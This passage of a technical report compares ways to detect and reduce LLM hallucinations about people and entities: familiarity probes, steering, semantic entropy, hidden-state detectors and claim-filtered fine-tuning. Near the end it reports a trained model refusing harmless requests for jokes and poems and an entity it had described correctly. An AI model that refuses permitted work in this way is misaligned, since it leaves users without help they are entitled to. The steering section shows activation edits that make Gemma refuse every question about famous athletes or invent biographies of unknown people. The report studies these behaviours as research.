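Steering shows how blunt a control based on familiarity can be. For Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka subtracted the average hidden state for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones. He scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction d, then added a multiple of it at every token in layer 30:

h(new) = h + α · rms(h) · d

Here rms(h) is the typical size of a component of h, so a given α has a similar effect on large and small hidden states. Refusals on famous athletes rose from 24% to 100% at α = −24, where the added vector is about 0.4 times as long as the hidden state. Refusals on obscure and invented athletes fell from 73% to zero at α = 8, and Gemma then produced fluent biographies of people it had no information about.

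Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal and often turned the text into nonsense, so disturbing the model is not enough to cause refusals. But Brzezinka asked only one "who is" question per athlete, so the experiment cannot show whether moderate steering along the direction d would make the model stop mentioning an athlete's false titles before it stopped mentioning his sport. The method gives no reason to expect this, because d is the same for every fact.

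Gemma's refusals without steering also partly follow familiarity, and they vary by type of entity. Among the famous athletes, those it refused to describe tended to have low familiarity scores (AUROC 0.96). In the larger follow-up dataset, it refused in 52 to 64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities. If this pattern extends to more specific questions, Gemma would rarely refuse to give an obscure statistic about a large city.

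### A readable signal that leads to no refusals

The Bielik models almost never refuse, even though a probe can detect their familiarity with a name almost perfectly. To count refusals, Brzezinka first searched the answers about athletes for six typical refusal phrases. The only match was a song title, and the search missed both real refusals. He then had Claude Haiku 4.5 classify all 2,520 answers, with human checks on a random sample. This found the two refusals and one hedge. Both refusals came from the largest model, one about an obscure athlete and one about an invented one.

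Gemma often refused even when instructed to answer in one sentence, so the difference between it and the Bielik models probably comes from how developers tuned them, though Brzezinka did not test the Bielik models without that instruction. In the follow-up, the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models each gave 1,600 answers, including 400 about invented names, and never refused. A better familiarity signal would not change this behaviour unless training or an external system linked it to a decision to refuse.

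### Asking the same question several times

Semantic entropy measures whether a model gives the same answer each time. The system samples several answers, groups them by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread over the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. For five answers, H is 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.50 if four agree and one differs, and 1.61 if all five differ. A high value suggests that the model's answer may be wrong.

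Brzezinka calculated semantic entropy from the five answers per athlete in the first Bielik study. Claude Sonnet 5 put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. Semantic entropy separated athletes with five correct answers from the rest with AUROCs of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.87 in the three larger models. The smallest model had no such athletes, so Brzezinka could not calculate an AUROC for it.

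The 0.87 is not comparable with the familiarity probe's results among famous athletes, because it covers all 126 athletes, two thirds of them obscure or invented. In the largest model, semantic entropy separated famous athletes from invented ones at 0.83 and from obscure ones at 0.93, an average of 0.88. Under the strict grading, 19 of the famous athletes had five correct answers and 23 did not. If all 84 obscure and invented athletes count as wrong, and semantic entropy is no better than chance among the famous ones, the overall AUROC would still be:

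(23 × 0.5 + 84 × 0.88) / 107 = 0.80

Most of the 0.87 could therefore come from the difference between famous and unfamiliar athletes. The remaining 0.07 suggests that semantic entropy also detects some errors about famous athletes, but this calculation cannot show how many.

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for a correct answer repeated every time. If the model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.9, all five samples will agree on it 59% of the time. Taking ten samples would reduce that to 35%, but more samples don't help when the model always gives the same wrong answer.

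Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found such a case in the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen 3. They asked what share of the matter in the universe is dark matter, wording the question five ways and sampling two answers to each. All ten answers were 27%, while the reference response was about 85%. Dark matter does make up about 27% of the universe's total matter and energy, so the model gave a real figure for a different quantity. This resembles the errors that Cheang and colleagues traced to real associations, where the model was about as confident as when it was right.

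Inconsistency between answers may also become a weaker warning of error as models grow. Average semantic entropy for famous athletes fell from 0.91 in the smallest Bielik model to 0.26 in the largest. The largest model's answers were more often correct, but Brzezinka notes that a consistent answer can still contain an invented detail.

### Checking before or after the answer

A check made before the model answers takes little compute and can send a question straight to a search engine, while one made afterwards can use the answer itself. In the follow-up study, Brzezinka compared both kinds on 320 entities per model, 240 real and 80 invented. The early check was the familiarity probe, trained on other entities to tell real names from invented ones. The later checks were semantic entropy and three published detectors that read the model's hidden states during the answer: MIND, EigenTrack and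 D²HScore. Brzezinka rebuilt these three with some changes, so his results may not match those of the original versions.

Each method ranks the entities from safest to riskiest. If the system answers only for the k safest, some share of those answers will be wrong. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages this share over every possible k:

AURC = (1/n) · Σ (wrong answers among the k safest) / k

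Lower values are better. The last column below is calculated from the results for the other three models.

| | Bielik-11B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM-12B | Average | Average without Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share wrong with no check | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| **Before the answer:** familiarity probe | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| **After:** semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
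| **After:** MIND | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| **After:** EigenTrack | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| **After:** D²HScore | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

All four later checks beat the probe on average, but this advantage depends on the results for Gemma. The judge counted most of Gemma's refusals as correct, so a method could do well by ranking refusals as safe. The probe ranked many of them as risky because they concerned unfamiliar names. When Brzezinka removed the refusals, Gemma's answers were mostly wrong for 90% of the remaining entities, and no method was useful for telling those entities from the rest.

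Without Gemma, semantic entropy and the probe perform almost equally well, and the probe does better than the other three methods. The probe needs only one pass through the prompt, while semantic entropy needs five complete answers and another model to group them. For Bielik, a perfect ranking would score about 0.55, so both methods achieved roughly half of the possible improvement.

This comparison favours the probe, though, because the error rates include the 80 invented names, which the probe learned to detect and for which every specific answer is wrong. On real entities alone, semantic entropy was slightly better than the probe at predicting when answers would be mostly wrong, both for Bielik (AUROC 0.81 against 0.76) and for PLLuM (0.78 against 0.72). The sample was too small to show which method is better.

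The probe's score also needs rescaling before a system can use it as a probability of error, because it estimates whether the name is real. The score differed from the observed error rates by an average of 41 to 64 percentage points, and rescaling it using graded answers cut that gap to 6 points or less. However, giving every entity the model's overall error rate would close the gap completely without separating right answers from wrong ones.

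This comparison used only one question per entity, so it cannot show which method would catch a false answer about Lewandowski's debut club while allowing a correct one about his birthplace.

### Reading the answer as the model writes it

A check made before the model answers also cannot tell right samples from wrong ones. If a model names the right debut club in three samples and a wrong one in two, the hidden state at the last prompt token is the same in all five, so a probe there gives them all the same score. A probe at the club's name can tell them apart, because by then the model has produced a particular answer.

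Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probe the exact answer within a longer response. A separate language model, with some simple rules, first finds the words that answer the question. The researchers then read the hidden states at the token before the answer, the answer's first and last tokens, and the token after it. According to Brzezinka's summary, they found that information about truthfulness was concentrated in the answer tokens, but that their probes transferred poorly between datasets.

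Long responses are harder to check because they contain many claims. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each token for hallucination as the model writes. They automatically labelled names and similar details in long responses as supported or hallucinated. Linear probes did far better than measures of the model's uncertainty, and adding small trainable adjustments to the model's weights improved them further. The method worked in models with up to 70 billion parameters. The probes also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they were trained only on entities, so they detect more than unfamiliar names.

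These probes are a promising way to catch errors about known entities because they can give different scores to different details about the same person. But a false detail that comes from a real association, such as Chicago as Obama's birthplace, may still look much like a true one.

A system can also use an internal signal to change the answer while the model is writing it. In *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), the signal measures how much a candidate token depends on a group of layers involved in factual recall:

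δ(v) = log p(v) − log p₋(v)

Here p(v) is the normal probability of token v, and p₋(v) is its probability after the researchers switch off the multi-layer perceptrons in those layers. The signal was generally high for factual words, but extreme peaks were more common for hallucinated ones. Their method therefore favours tokens with moderately high values and penalises those with very high ones. A small probe estimates the signal so that the model doesn't have to run twice.

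The results were mixed. In biographies by Llama 3.1 8B, the share of supported claims rose from 47% to 67%, but it barely changed for the Mistral and Qwen models. On Natural Questions, the share of Llama's answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 10.1% to 1.8%. A score that gives partial credit fell only from 25.2 to 23.4, so longer or differently worded answers may explain much of the drop in exact matches.

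### Giving a less specific answer

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* treats a more general answer as an alternative to refusal. For example, a model might lack the region where the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper was born but still have enough information to answer "a region in Australia", which is less informative than "Victoria" but still true. "Gricean" refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers try to be as informative as the conversation requires but assert only what they have good reason to believe.

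The experiments used Pythia models, whose training text is public. The researchers replaced real names with invented ones of a similar background, then searched the training text for samples of both. Depending on the relation, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, and the median invented name at most twice. A probe at the last token of the name separated the two groups with an AUROC above 0.90 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. It worked somewhat worse for people's places of birth and death, where the invented names appeared in the training text most often.

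The models still gave mostly specific answers for both real and invented names. To check whether an unlucky first word had committed them to a specific answer, the researchers wrote complete answers and measured how unexpected a correct general answer and an incorrect specific one were under each model. Smaller models preferred the general answers, but larger ones preferred the incorrect specific ones. Adding more context about the person strengthened this preference.

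The prompts may explain part of the result. Text such as "Allan Peiper was born in" usually continues with a place name, and "his hometown" would be an odd continuation whether or not the model knew the place. Pythia models only continue text and have had no training as assistants, so a recent chat model might behave differently.

The experiments also compare real names with invented ones, rather than known and unknown facts about the same person. A familiarity signal could prompt a more general answer about an invented cyclist, but not about Lewandowski's debut club, because the model would recognise his name.

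Disagreement between sampled answers might show which part of an answer to keep. Suppose five answers about a player name four different Polish clubs. The semantic entropy is high, but every answer implies that the club is Polish, so the system could say only that instead of refusing. The shared detail could itself be a guess from the player's name, however. This approach also would not help with the dark matter figure, where every sample agreed.

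### Training on the claims a model can recall

The remaining option is to change what the model learns to say. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it on example responses. If a response contains facts that the base model has not learned, this training rewards it for stating them anyway. Gekhman and colleagues linked such training to hallucination, and Becker and colleagues later tried to prevent it by editing the responses claim by claim.

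They started with 3,468 prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a public collection written by volunteers. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. GPT-5-mini splits a response into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that depends on factual knowledge.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
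4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

For Qwen 3 4B, 79% of these claims counted as known. The researchers compared the method with three others. FLAME trains the model on its own responses, and Evidence Rewrite does the same after removing claims that Wikipedia does not support. UNITcut keeps the original responses but removes claims that the model considers improbable.

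They then asked each trained model for 500 biographies and for descriptions of 500 varied entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. Another model checked each claim against Wikipedia or search results. The table gives the number of refusals and the number and share of claims that were supported.

| Training responses | Biographies | Varied entities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 refusals; 5,061 supported (36%) | 2 refusals; 8,059 supported (77%) |
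| FLAME | 6 refusals; 5,066 supported (34%) | 6 refusals; 7,882 supported (73%) |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 refusals; 3,663 supported (42%) | 1 refusal; 7,842 supported (80%) |
| UNITcut | 3 refusals; 5,043 supported (45%) | 0 refusals; 8,111 supported (81%) |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 refusals; 2,561 supported (56%) | 55 refusals; 6,157 supported (84%) |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but it loses half of the supported claims in the biographies. UNITcut is arguably the better compromise. Based on its percentages, the biographies contain about 2,900 fewer unsupported claims than with the original training, and almost as many supported ones.

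In the table, Recall Rewrite raises the average share of true claims from 36% to 56%, more by refusing to describe people the model knew little about than by describing the others more accurately. On the 248 people described by both the Recall Rewrite model and the one trained on the original responses, the share rose by less, from 49% to 56%.

The varied entities are more relevant to known-entity errors, because the model already described most of them fairly well. For the 444 that both models described, Recall Rewrite reduced the average response from 17.1 true and 4.5 false claims to 13.8 true and 2.6 false. Selecting individual claims therefore lost 1.7 true claims for each false one prevented, compared with 3.8 if the model had refused to describe these entities at all.

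The Brandenburg Gate example shows Recall Rewrite at its best. The model trained on the original responses correctly placed the gate in Berlin, but falsely wrote that it commemorates the Peace of Westphalia and is made of white marble with four fluted columns. After Recall Rewrite, the model still identified the gate and gave its construction dates correctly, but left out the false details. Its response contained 11 supported claims and no false ones.

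In other cases, the same training removed too much or made the answer worse. The model refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, although the version trained on the original responses had made 21 claims about it, all correct. Its description of the Pokémon character Glaceon went from 4 false claims to 15. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, many of them requests for jokes or poems. The researchers attribute this to the edited training data, which included refusals of harmless requests such as "Tell me a funny joke!"

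To test whether unknown claims cause the errors, Becker and colleagues varied their share in the training responses while keeping the prompts and the number of training refusals fixed. When all the training claims were known, 52% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39% when none were known and 40% when half were. Whether the model knows the training claims therefore seems to matter, but removing only some of the unknown ones brought almost no benefit in this experiment. The model trained only on known claims also refused 214 biographies, compared with 4 and 13 for the other two, so part of its advantage again came from which people it described.
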